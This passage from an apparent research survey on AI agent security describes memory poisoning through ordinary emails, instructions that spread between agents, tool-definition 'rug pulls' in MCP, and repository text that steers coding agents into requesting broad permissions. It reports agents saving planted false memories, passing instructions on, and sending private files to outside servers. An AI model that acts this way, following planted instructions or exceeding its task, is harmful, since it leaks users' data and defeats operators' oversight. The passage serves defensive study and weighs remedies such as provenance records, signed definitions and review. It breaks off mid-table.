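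The log also works only if someone notices the bad item and records its withdrawal. Users usually make corrections in ordinary text. When Shen and colleagues announced a policy change that way, three of the five systems never marked the old policy as withdrawn, and the other two did so in four of nine and six of nine cases. In Cai and colleagues' design, the parent controls the log, so a parent that still follows the planted instruction has no reason to withdraw it and could withdraw a genuine safety rule instead.

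An operator who cannot trace everything the instruction influenced could end all the subagents that started after it arrived, restore memory from an earlier copy and run the work again. This loses legitimate work, but more selective repair can damage harmless memories. In *MemSecBench* (2026), a test of memory poisoning, agents removed the harmful memory in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but removed it and left the harmless memories intact in only 62.5%. Restoring an earlier state also requires a rollback mechanism, which *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found in only 27 of them.

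## False memories planted through ordinary messages

The attacks on subagents began with a parent agent whose memory already held a planted instruction. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stranger could plant a false memory with a single email. The attacker has no access to the agent and never sees its replies. During a routine inbox check, the agent reads the email and saves a false fact or preference in a file it keeps between sessions, such as its profile of the user. The user sees only a normal summary of the mail. In a later session, the user asks an ordinary question and gets an answer based on the false entry. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

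### From the email to the later action

The attack has four stages: reading, writing, retrieval and effect. The agent may read the mail because the user asks it to or because a timer starts it. In a timed run, it typically contacts the user only if a preset condition is met, so the user may not see a summary. In either case, the agent decides what to write to memory.

Whether the agent retrieves a false memory depends on which file it wrote the memory to, because OpenClaw loads the user profile automatically but not old daily logs. A retrieved memory has an effect only if the agent relies on it.

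Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built 108 test cases, each with an inbox containing one malicious email among harmless ones, a false memory to plant, and a question to ask in a new session. The false memories could harm, for example, the user's health, finances or computer security. The researchers trained a small language model to write the malicious emails, using 52 of the cases and a stand-in for the victim's agent, and tested it on the other 56.

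The table gives success rates in percent, first for timed runs and then for runs the user started. The Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, and the others ran on OpenClaw.

| Model | Memory written | Hidden from the user | Later behaviour affected | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96 / 95 | 100 / 82 | 88 / 88 | 88 / 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 / 52 | 73 / 52 | 71 / 48 | 71 / 48 |
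| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 / 93 | 95 / 80 | 82 / 89 | 80 / 71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96 / 89 | 100 / 96 | 91 / 80 | 91 / 77 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96 / 96 | 88 / 52 | 86 / 86 | 75 / 43 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95 / 98 | 95 / 21 | 82 / 86 | 79 / 21 |

Retrieval has no separate column because these agents load their main memory files automatically. When the researchers replaced the files with Mem0, a database that the agent has to search, the whole attack still succeeded in 86% of timed runs with GPT-5.4, on both OpenClaw and Hermes.

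The figures for later behaviour are high partly because of how the researchers selected cases. From 200 candidates, they kept only those in which GPT-5.4 acted on the false memory when they put it directly into the agent's files. This selection does not affect the rates for writing the memory. The researchers also started every run from a clean workspace and assumed that the email had already passed any spam filter. Much simpler emails, which just asked the agent to save something silently, never worked on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an operator who tested only those would have thought both models safe.

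MiniMax-M2.5 stored nearly every false memory, but when a user had asked for the summary, its replies revealed most of them because it tends to include its intermediate reasoning. Models that give short, tidy replies may therefore make this attack harder to notice.

### Why the delay matters

In an example from *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), an attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address. When the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the agent sends the message to the attacker.

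A check when the email arrives or when the agent later sends the message would probably find nothing wrong. The email only leads the agent to note a new address, and colleagues do change their addresses. When the agent sends the message, the request comes from the real user and the address comes from the agent's own memory. To catch the attack, a filter on incoming mail would need evidence that the address was false, and a check on outgoing mail would need a record of who supplied it. The two events may be days and several sessions apart, linked only by a memory entry that may not name its source.

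Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested three existing defences at the first of these moments. DataSentinel, which scans incoming text for planted instructions, missed 92% of the malicious emails. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of an agent's actions, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude Code SDK agent. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, still stored the false memory 49% of the time.

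A stored memory also gives the attacker more than one chance. Let w be the probability that the agent writes the memory, r the probability that a relevant request retrieves it, and a the probability that the agent then acts on it. The chance that one relevant request causes harm is w × r × a. With purely illustrative values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, this is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27.

If the user makes n relevant requests, the chance of harm at least once is

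w × [1 − (1 − ra)ⁿ],

which comes to about 0.75 for five requests. Halving r lowers this to 0.50, and halving w lowers it to 0.37. In this model, a check before writing is worth more than an equally good check at retrieval, because the false memory has to pass the first check only once but gets past the second if it succeeds on any of five attempts. The formula treats the requests as independent, which is generous to the attacker, since an agent that ignores an entry once will probably ignore it again. It also allows the attacker only one email.

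### Competition from legitimate memories

Earlier attacks needed more access than the ability to send an email. AgentPoison (2024) assumed an attacker who could write directly to the memory store and planted entries that the agent would retrieve when a request contained a chosen trigger. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), AgentPoison succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary questions, but it targeted agents that share one memory among many users, so one user's questions could affect another's answers. Its reported success rate was 76.8%.

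In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated MINJA against an agent that answers hospital staff's questions from patient records. The attack is meant to make the agent use a second patient's record whenever someone asks about the first. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the first patient, the rates fell to 6.7% and zero.

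The agent retrieved the three stored questions whose spelling was closest to the new one. Poisoned entries mention both patients' numbers, so they matched a question about the first patient less closely than legitimate entries did. Llama still accepted almost all the poisoned entries but followed the correct examples. Retrieving more entries can make an agent less safe. When the researchers raised the number from three to ten, the attack's success rate recovered to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

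Filling an agent's memory with ordinary entries may not protect it from false ones. Torres and colleagues filled their agents' memories with a simulated working week before attacking them. They tested 16 scenarios on five memory designs with four models, and the agents stored 98% of the false memories. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later requests retrieved about 94% of them, and across all the models about 60% took effect. The attacks probably worked despite the existing entries mainly because Torres and colleagues worded their messages to resemble the requests that would later retrieve the false memories. A false entry also doesn't have to compete with others for retrieval if the agent saves it in a file that loads every time.

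### Instructions that spread

An agent can also pass a planted memory on to other agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions that an OpenClaw agent copies into AGENTS.md and then recommends to every agent it meets. The instructions reached each new agent through a web page, a direct message or a skill (an add-on package from a public marketplace). The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models and counted a trial as a success only if the victim saved the instructions, carried out a harmful task after a restart and passed the instructions on.

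The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. It succeeded most often through skills (82%), compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. In a separate test, the instructions were still in the file after five restarts for all 90 infected agents. Some agents spread the instructions without carrying out the harmful task, so an operator who looked only for harmful actions would have missed them. With Kimi-K2.5, 65% saved the instructions, 55% passed them on and 48% ran the task.

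Such instructions spread on their own if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. This happens when k × p > 1, where k is the number of agents it meets in a given period and p is the probability of infecting each one. Zhang, Wei and colleagues assume five contacts, so even the most resistant model, with p = 0.40, gives 5 × 0.40 = 2. However, their agents talked in a quiet channel and had up to three attempts at each target. In practice, other messages and watchful people would slow the spread.

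Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied goals and beliefs that spread by persuasion in *Mind Viruses*. In one experiment, they gave one of six agents on a coding project an ideology to promote and let it send private messages to the others. Harmless causes such as whale welfare spread more easily than harmful ones. Advocacy of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. It spread poorly when the agent promoting it could reach only one teammate, who would have had to convince the rest.

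In a second experiment, pairs of agents met briefly, and the software then wiped their contexts but kept their files, so the message had to survive in those files to reach the next agent. About 88% of infected agents had saved it in SOUL.md, which loads in every session, and 55% of their later meetings produced a new infection. Among agents that had saved it elsewhere, the figure was 17%, mostly because they never mentioned the message again. A large part of the problem was therefore that agents could edit a file they always read.

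The messages also changed as agents retold them. For example, a message about the dominance of the United States became one about dependence on a type of computer system. Persuasion alone failed to produce a lasting chain on a local imitation of Moltbook, the social network for agents. The researchers also found several attempts on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

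A short warning about self-spreading ideas in SOUL.md stopped almost all infections, even when the researchers developed new messages to get around it. Some agents with the warning even persuaded infected ones to clean their files. Zhang, Wei and colleagues had much less success with written rules. The strictest set, which told agents never to change their own files at the request of a message, web page or skill, lowered the attacks' success rate from 65% to 37%. When the rules failed, the model typically found the rule and the planted instruction in the same file and followed the more specific one. The two studies used different models and attacks. A warning is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but an operator should not rely on it.

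### Recording the source

A record of who supplied each memory would let an agent treat a stranger's claim differently from the user's instruction. Torres and colleagues use this idea in AM-Sentry, which checks memories before the agent saves them and again at retrieval. In the middle of its three settings for saving, a language model gives each candidate four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary software combines them:

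U = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × reliability
V = type × (1 − origin)

The software saves the memory only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in such an email therefore gets V = 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the software rejects it.

This rule can fail to stop the false email address. Contact details have a type score of only 0.1, which gives V = 0.08. If the model rates the address as essential but unreliable, U is 0.6 and the software saves it. An attacker who knew the rule could therefore state a false fact instead of giving an instruction. The strictest setting handles this better because it rejects any entry that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour for the worse, whatever its other scores. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced the attack's success with little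 loss of usefulness in the agents.

Software should get a text's source from the mail system or tool that supplied it, since a model that infers the source from the wording can be wrong. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a defence that scores trust mainly from the content. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score, and 54 of the 82 were malicious. A second check at retrieval would have let all 54 through, because it used the same scores.

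A claim can be false even when its source is recorded accurately. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that a malicious email can come from a real colleague's compromised account or arrive as a forwarded message. In the online shop, the supervisor could see from a source label that a customer had said the reseller was exempt from sending photographs, but someone would still have to look up the agreement to check.

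### Approval before writing

In *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025), people review everything an office agent has learned before it starts its real work. The researchers tried to plant 60 harmful instructions, such as a rule to delete old file versions without asking. Automatic filters stopped 47, and the reviewers removed the other 13.

The review also made the agent more useful, because the reviewers corrected its mistakes. On PowerPoint tasks, one agent's success rate rose from 25% without memory to 47% with unreviewed memory and 52% with reviewed memory. The main drawback is that the memory stays frozen after the review, so the agent cannot learn anything new while it works. Reviewers needed about 8.4 seconds per entry with software that highlighted doubtful phrases. At that speed, reviewing an agent that saved 1,000 entries a day would take 2 hours and 20 minutes daily.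 The researchers had also fixed the 60 instructions in advance, and many were obviously dangerous, whereas a plausible change of address would be harder for a reviewer to catch.

A lighter measure is to make the agent report what it did, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested by adding a request for a report to the user's instructions. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the share of attacks that passed all the stages unnoticed fell from 75% to 2%, but the agent still wrote the false memory 68% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fifth of the attacks still went unnoticed. The report helps only if the user reads it and deletes the false memory, so it helps little in a scheduled run that sends the user nothing. A better design would save the entry only after the user approved it.

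### Checks at retrieval

A check at retrieval can compare a memory with other evidence before the agent uses it. A-MemGuard (2025) looks for memories that lead the agent's reasoning to a different conclusion than its other memories do. Torres and colleagues point out that this method does not suit memories of simple facts, which contain no reasoning to compare. AM-Sentry's own retrieval check discards memories that contradict trusted information, contain instructions from an untrusted source or are irrelevant to the request.

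Checking new entries against older memories is difficult because correct updates also contradict them. If a colleague changes her address, the new entry conflicts with the old one just as a false entry would. A strict check would keep the agent using outdated information, while a lenient one would accept the attack. An attacker can also avoid the conflict by inventing a fact about something the memory doesn't cover.

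Li and colleagues' AutoRedClaw tests suggest that stronger protection can make agents less useful. Attackers succeeded in planting instructions in OpenClaw's lasting files 66% of the time, and the agent completed 79% of its ordinary tasks. On SeClaw, a framework designed for security, the figures were 13% and 53%, and on ZeroClaw they were 26% and 72%. Across the frameworks, SOUL.md was the easiest text file to poison, and agents were most likely to obey instructions in AGENTS.md. An operator could therefore lock both files and apply looser rules to ordinary notes.

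### Undoing a false memory

If an operator discovers a malicious email, a record of each memory entry's source lets them find the entries that came from it. The operator also needs dated copies of the memory to restore the entries that the false ones replaced, and a record of what the agent did in the meantime, because deleting a false address does not recall messages already sent to it. Copies held by subagents need to be corrected separately. Limits on what an agent may do, whatever its memory contains, can reduce the damage before anyone notices the attack.

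OpenClaw's sandbox is the closest thing to an automatic rollback in these experiments. It runs the agent's tools in an isolated container and discards all file changes when the session ends. Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested it against their self-spreading instructions. No attack survived, on any model or by any route, because the instructions never reached the permanent copy of AGENTS.md. An adaptive attacker would have to escape the container, since better wording would not help. But the agent also loses any useful notes it saved during the session, which removes much of the benefit of a lasting memory. The researchers found 82 readable OpenClaw configurations on GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on.

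Restoring memory after the fact works less well if other agents keep sending the same instructions. Zhang, Wei and colleagues estimate the share of agents infected in the long run as

1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + kp),

where γ is the share of infected agents that operators clean in each period. Even if operators cleaned half of them each time, 37% of agents would remain infected with the most resistant model and 58% with the least resistant. Setting the formula to zero gives the cleaning rate needed to end the outbreak,

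γ = kp / (1 + kp),

which is 67% per period for the most resistant model and 81% for the least. These are projections from an assumed five contacts per agent, not observations. They also assume that a cleaned agent is as easy to infect as before, so an operator who restores an agent's memory should also block the route by which the instructions arrived.

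## Tools that change after they are approved

An operator can lock an agent's own instruction files, but much of what the agent reads about its tools comes from outside. Whoever runs an MCP server writes its tool descriptions and can change them, and the code behind them, at any time. The user or operator often approves a tool only once, based on how it looked at the time.

Many tools are at stake. In July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits.

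### How an agent gets a tool

An agent connects to MCP servers through a part of its software called the client. The client asks a server for its tools, and the server returns a definition of each one. Under the *Tools* part of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), a definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema listing the inputs the tool accepts. The client puts these definitions into the model's context. When the model chooses a tool, it writes the inputs, the client sends them to the server, and the server runs its code and returns a result.

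For the online shop's task board, the tool's name might be "post_case", its description "Adds a case to the shared board", and its schema two text fields for the order number and a summary. The model never sees the code and decides when to use the tool from the definition alone, which makes the definition a good place for prompt injection. Hiding instructions there is usually called tool poisoning. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a list of 38 threats to MCP, point out that instructions can be hidden in the schema as well as in the description.

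How a tool is approved depends on the client. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a typical client that may ask the user for approval when it first encounters a tool or when the tool needs a particular permission. The user decides based on a description that the tool's maker wrote and nobody has verified. A tool's definition can also include annotations about its behavior, such as that it only reads data. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) explained in March that these annotations are only hints. Clients must distrust them by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

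### The rug pull

Bhatt and colleagues use the term "rug pull" for an attack in which a provider gets a tool approved and then changes what it does without triggering a new request for consent. For example, the provider of the shop's task board could add a sentence to the board's description telling agents to include each customer's home address in the summary. It could leave the description alone and change the code so that the board sends a copy of every post to someone else. It could also move the board to a computer that another company controls.

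Only the first of these changes the model's context. The list of tool names stays the same in all three cases, so an operator who compared the current list with the approved one would find no difference.

### An approval tied to a name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. A project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, each with a name, a command that Cursor runs on the user's computer, and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry when it first appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that Cursor tied the approval to the entry's name and did not check whether the command had changed.

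Researchers at the security company Check Point added an entry with a harmless command, had the victim approve it and then replaced the command. Cursor ran the new command without another approval prompt, and ran it again whenever the victim opened the project. For this to work, the attacker had to be able to edit a repository that the victim also used. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), lists Cursor versions up to 1.2.4 as affected and adds that an attacker who could already write files on the victim's computer could do the same.

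Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but in the researchers' tests, any change to an entry, even an added space, now produced a new prompt.

This was easy to fix because the old and new commands were both in a file on the user's machine, and Cursor only had to compare them. The fix covers only what is in that file. If an entry's command fetches the latest version of a package, the entry stays the same when the package's author publishes a new version, so Cursor detects no change.

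An approval prompt can also fail when nothing changes afterward, if the software acts before the user answers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes two such flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed. Before the user had decided whether to trust a project, one let the project's code run and the other could leak the user's API keys.

### The package that copied its users' mail

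Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark, appeared on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The security company Koi discovered that 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every email to the developer's address.

The package was also an impostor from the beginning. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository.

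Koi writes that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. The dates in The Hacker News (2025) suggest that this one took about two days, since the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The package had 1,643 downloads in all. Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day is a guess. It assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi sells a product that blocks such packages. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from machines where people had installed it.

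The agents had little chance of noticing the change, because the tool still sent email as described and reported success. A user who approved every call would have missed it too, because a client shows the inputs the model chose, and the package added the hidden recipient afterwards. Blocking connections to unfamiliar servers would probably also have failed, since the copies left through Postmark with the real mail. Catching them would have required comparing the recipients in the final request to Postmark with the ones the agent had asked for.

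### Signed definitions and renewed consent

Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP. The maker of a tool signs its definition with a private key. The signature covers the name, description, schema, version number and required permissions, and any change to these requires a new signed version. When the user approves definition D₀, the client stores its version number v₀ and its hash H(D₀).

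Suppose the server later offers a definition D with version number v. The client then works through these rules:

1. If the signature is not valid, reject the tool.
2. If v = v₀ and H(D) = H(D₀), use the tool without asking.
3. If v = v₀ but H(D) ≠ H(D₀), record tampering and ask the user again.
4. If v > v₀, ask the user to approve the new version.
5. If v < v₀, allow, warn or block, according to local policy.

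The third rule seems too lenient. If the text has changed under an old version number and the signature is still valid, either the maker has broken the rule about new versions or someone has stolen the key. The client could refuse the tool, but ETDI leaves the decision to the user, who has less information than the client. The fifth rule also needs a strict setting, because an attacker who cannot forge a signature could still offer an old, properly signed version with a known flaw.

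The hash alone would have been enough to address the Cursor flaw. For postmark-mcp, a signature would have helped on the first day if clients had known Postmark's public key and required a signature that matched it, because the impostor could not have signed with Postmark's private key. But if users had accepted the developer's own key, every version, including 1.0.16, would have carried a valid signature. A signature shows who made a change, so it doesn't protect users when the tool's developer is the attacker.

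### What a hash cannot catch

If the hash of a tool's current definition matches the hash of the approved one, the client can be confident that the two definitions are the same. The tool may still behave differently than it did when it was approved, because its behaviour depends on code that is not part of the definition.

| What changes | Hash of the definition | What else the client could check |
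|---|---|---|
| Description or schema | Changes | Nothing else needed |
| Code of a package on the user's computer | Can stay the same | A hash of the package |
| Address of a remote server | Can stay the same | A stored copy of the address |
| Code on a remote server | Can stay the same | Only the tool's behaviour |

Bhatt and colleagues try to cover the case in the last row by adding to the definition a hash of the server's API contract, which formally describes the requests the server accepts and the answers it gives. If the provider adds a new kind of request, the hash changes and the user has to approve the tool again. However, a server can do something extra with the data without changing its contract, as postmark-mcp did with its hidden recipient. The provider also supplies the hash, and a dishonest provider has no reason to update it.

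A hash of the whole package would have changed at version 1.0.16. The user would have seen a prompt about an update whose code had one bad line somewhere past line 230. Package hashes work well when someone has reviewed the exact code in the new version and found it safe. But they miss harmful code that was in the package from the start and activates only on a certain date or follows instructions fetched from a website.

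With a remote server, the client has no code to hash. The shop's operator could run a private copy of the task board, so that the code changes only when the operator installs an update. Otherwise, the operator could limit the data sent to the board, for example to order numbers without customers' names, or apply written rules to each call regardless of the tool's description.

### The specification of July 2026

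*MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026) reported that MCP did not require signatures or fixed versions for tool definitions, so a server could pass an audit and behave differently later. The July revision does not appear to have changed this. Its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes neither signed definitions nor a requirement to ask users to approve a tool again when its definition changes.

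The revision does more to keep clients up to date. A server may change its list of tools over time, and it must now state how long a client can treat each list as fresh. The specification's example uses 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. A server that offers change notices should also send them to every client that has subscribed. A client that follows all of these rules can still pass a poisoned tool description to the model within minutes of its publication. Prompt updates are useful when the server is honest, but they also leave less time to notice a bad update.

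A new rule bars a server from showing different tools on different connections, or changing its tool list as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. The server may still vary the list according to the caller's credentials, so a reviewer who connects with a test account may not see the tools that the shop's agents see.

Human approval is still a recommendation, because the specification uses "should", which allows exceptions, rather than "must". Under the specification, there should always be a person who can refuse a tool call, and clients should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show the user the inputs.

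The revision also puts the tool's name in a header of each web request, so that gateways, which are programs that sit between clients and servers, can authorise a call without reading the rest of it. A gateway that relied on the name alone would repeat Cursor's mistake, because the name can stay the same when everything behind it changes. Server names do not prove identity either, since the specification does not guarantee that they are unique.

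### What clients do

There is little evidence about how clients handle changes to tool definitions. Bhatt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that standard clients typically do not fetch and verify a tool's full definition again before each use. Cursor now prompts the user for approval again when its configuration file changes, but that file contains the command that starts a server, not the tool definitions the server sends.

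In *MCP*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that the command-line version ignores change notices and keeps the old list of tools until the session restarts. This would give some accidental protection, because a new tool description could not reach the model mid-task, but a change to the code on a remote server would still take effect at once. The user wanted the list to update during the session, so that a server could start with one small tool and add others when needed, leaving more room in the model's context. A client that froze every list would break legitimate designs like this one.

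### How often servers change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) provides the best measurement so far. In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded the whole public MCP registry, an index of 21,643 servers, and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. The registry stores each server's description, the packages it uses and its web address, but not its tool definitions, so the study could not detect changes in the text that the model reads.

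| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or address | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| New description | 36.4% |
| Move to a different host | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. Every rewritten description counts, even a corrected spelling mistake, so the 40.6% measures how much of the registry changes, not how much of it is dangerous. The 370 servers that moved to a different host matter more for security. Kraishan expects that most of them simply changed hosting company, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish such a move from a takeover.

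Among the servers that changed, half changed on the day they were first published. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that has already changed, but this holds only for someone who installed the server on the day it was published. Developers often correct mistakes just after publishing, when a project has few users, and the median server in the registry had one GitHub star. Researchers would need to know when people approved a tool to measure how often tools change after approval.

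Servers can also disappear. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a scan of live servers, found that 41.6% of them were gone between two runs about 72 hours apart, though some may only have been switched off temporarily. If a client keeps an abandoned address on its approved list, someone else might acquire the address and inherit the approval.

### How many servers are unsafe

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for known patterns of weakness and then checked 294 of the findings by hand. Only 56% were real. The correction for each type of weakness is

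corrected rate = (servers flagged / servers scanned) × share of checked findings that were real.

The scanner flagged 152 servers (1.06%) for command injection, where an outsider's input can end up running as a command. Only 7 of the 42 findings that Kraishan checked were real, which lowers the estimate to 1.06% × 7/42, or about 0.18%. The estimate for serious weaknesses of all types fell from 11.1% of servers to roughly 7.6%. Most of these servers accept connections from the network without proper authentication.

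Servers with silent changes had about three times higher odds of a serious weakness than servers without them. Kraishan attributes both problems to careless maintenance, which seems more likely than one causing the other. Popularity was a weak guide to safety, so a user who approves a tool because it has many stars still knows little about how safe its code is.

Hasan and colleagues' earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers found ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2% and poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5%. Kraishan's scanner found no poisoned descriptions. The two results are hard to reconcile, but Kraishan's scanner may have missed some, because it recovered tool definitions from only about a third of the repositories and could not detect disguised instructions. Kraishan also suggests that published rates may differ as much because of the detectors as because of the servers. None of these figures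 measures how common rug pulls are, since a scan of one version cannot show that an earlier version was harmless.

### The same gap in data

An agent reads a tool's definition at one moment and relies on it later, as it does with many other things. Lilienthal and Hong used their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, to study time-of-check to time-of-use gaps, which are the same problem in ordinary data, such as a file or an account balance. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* argues that research on these gaps and research on MCP threats deal with the same problem, validating state, but have developed separately.

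Changed tools and changed data need different remedies, though. Data is supposed to change, so an agent has to read it again just before acting, as with the shop's lost parcel. A tool's definition has much less reason to change during a task, so a client can keep the approved version and refuse any other until someone has reviewed it. Tools are therefore easier to secure than data, at least against changes to their text.

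### The cost of asking again

The obvious objection to renewed consent is that people stop reading prompts when they see too many. Shen and colleagues list this "consent fatigue" as a threat in *MCP-38*. Kraishan's counts allow a rough estimate of how many prompts each policy would produce. The 8,900 servers went through 37,160 version changes, with 16,627 changes to the fields that the registry records and 441 moves to a different host. For a user with 20 such servers, this gives

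every new version: 20 × 37,160 / 8,900 ≈ 84 prompts,
every recorded change: 20 × 16,627 / 8,900 ≈ 37 prompts,
every move to a new host: 20 × 441 / 8,900 ≈ 1 prompt.

These totals cover the recorded history of the servers, which is eleven months at most. They are averages, raised by a few servers that publish constantly (one had published 1,159 versions). The second figure is also a maximum, because one update can include several changes. Even so, ETDI's rule of asking at every new version would interrupt this user more than twice as often as a rule based on recorded changes, and many of those prompts would concern updates with no visible difference. A prompt for a new host would be rare enough for people to take seriously. Kraishan recommends this prompt, along with a record of tool definitions in the registry and a machine-readable comparison of versions for clients.

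Skipping the approval prompt for low-risk tools works badly when their descriptions change. If the refunds agent has a weather tool, a new sentence in that tool's description enters the same context as the refund tool. The danger depends on everything the agent can do, not on the tool whose text has changed. Software also cannot safely approve wording-only changes automatically, because an attacker would change the wording.

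Refusing all updates is also risky. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used package for connecting to MCP servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. Anyone who had pinned the package to an old version and ignored updates would have stayed exposed.

A prompt also needs someone to answer it. If the task board's description changes at 2 a.m., the shop's agents can keep using the approved definition, provided the server still accepts the old inputs, or stop using the board and let cases wait until morning. Waiting is the safer default for unattended agents that can spend money or send mail. In a larger company, one person could review each new version for everyone, which takes far less attention than asking every employee and gives the reviewer time to read what has changed.

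## Coding agents that gain permissions as they work

An agent's permissions usually grow because the user agrees to expand them. This happens most often with coding agents, which read and edit the files of a software project (its repository) and run shell commands to build and test the program. The software around the model, called a harness, asks the user before running any command that no rule permits. To avoid repeating the same question, the harness offers to remember the user's approval. A remembered approval is a new permission, and it stays in P(t) after the task ends.

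### How one answer becomes a rule

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks to run a project's tests, the user can refuse, allow the command once, or allow it and not be asked again about commands that begin the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, this last choice usually saves a rule in the repository's settings folder that applies to every later session in that repository, but permission to edit files lapses when the session ends. Anthropic also suggests that teams share a settings file so that everyone who copies the repository starts with the same permissions.

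Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. OpenAI's Codex combines an approval policy with a sandbox that has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI explains elsewhere that Codex stores each rule as the opening words of a command and loads its rules when it starts.

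These rules match the text of a command, not its purpose. A rule for "git log" covers one way of reading a project's history, while a rule for "python" covers any Python program, including one that deletes files. Let B be the actions that the sandbox permits without a question, and let ⟦π⟧ be the actions that match a saved rule π. The agent can then act without asking on

Free(P) = B ∪ ⟦π₁⟧ ∪ ⟦π₂⟧ ∪ …

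for all the rules in P. Saving one more rule gives

Free(P ∪ {π}) = Free(P) ∪ ⟦π⟧,

so each saved rule either enlarges the set or leaves it unchanged. The harness only looks up whether an action belongs to the set. It does not ask whether the action serves the task for which the user approved the rule.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a stored allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A separate figure of 62% covers users who had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell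 command or used the mode that skips prompts altogether.

### Repository text that leads to a broad rule

An attacker who cannot edit an agent's permission rules may still influence which rules the agent asks for. In *From Approval to Abuse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted material in repositories and then gave agents the routine task of setting up the project, running it and reporting any problems. They used language models to design a project in which a broad permission would seem useful, test it on a copy of the same agent, and revise it after each failure.

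The researchers ran 25 cases on each of four combinations of agent and model. Each case had a goal outside the task, such as reading a private file, sending it to an outside server or deleting it. They counted the first stage as a success if the agent asked for rules that a language model judged broad enough to reach the goal. The first stage succeeded in 58 of the 100 cases, compared with 32 when a planted text simply told the agent to request the rule and none when the repositories were unmodified.

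In the second stage, the researchers assumed that the user had approved the rules. They changed the repository again, and the agent carried on with its task. In 47 of the 58 eligible cases, it reached the attacker's goal without another prompt. In one case, the project appeared to need a verification receipt, and the agent sent a personal document to an outside server to get it.

| Agent and model | Broad rule requested, of 25 | Goal reached if the user approves | Reached through the new rule |
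|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 17 of 17 | 13 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 14 of 18 | 11 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 13 of 14 | 9 |
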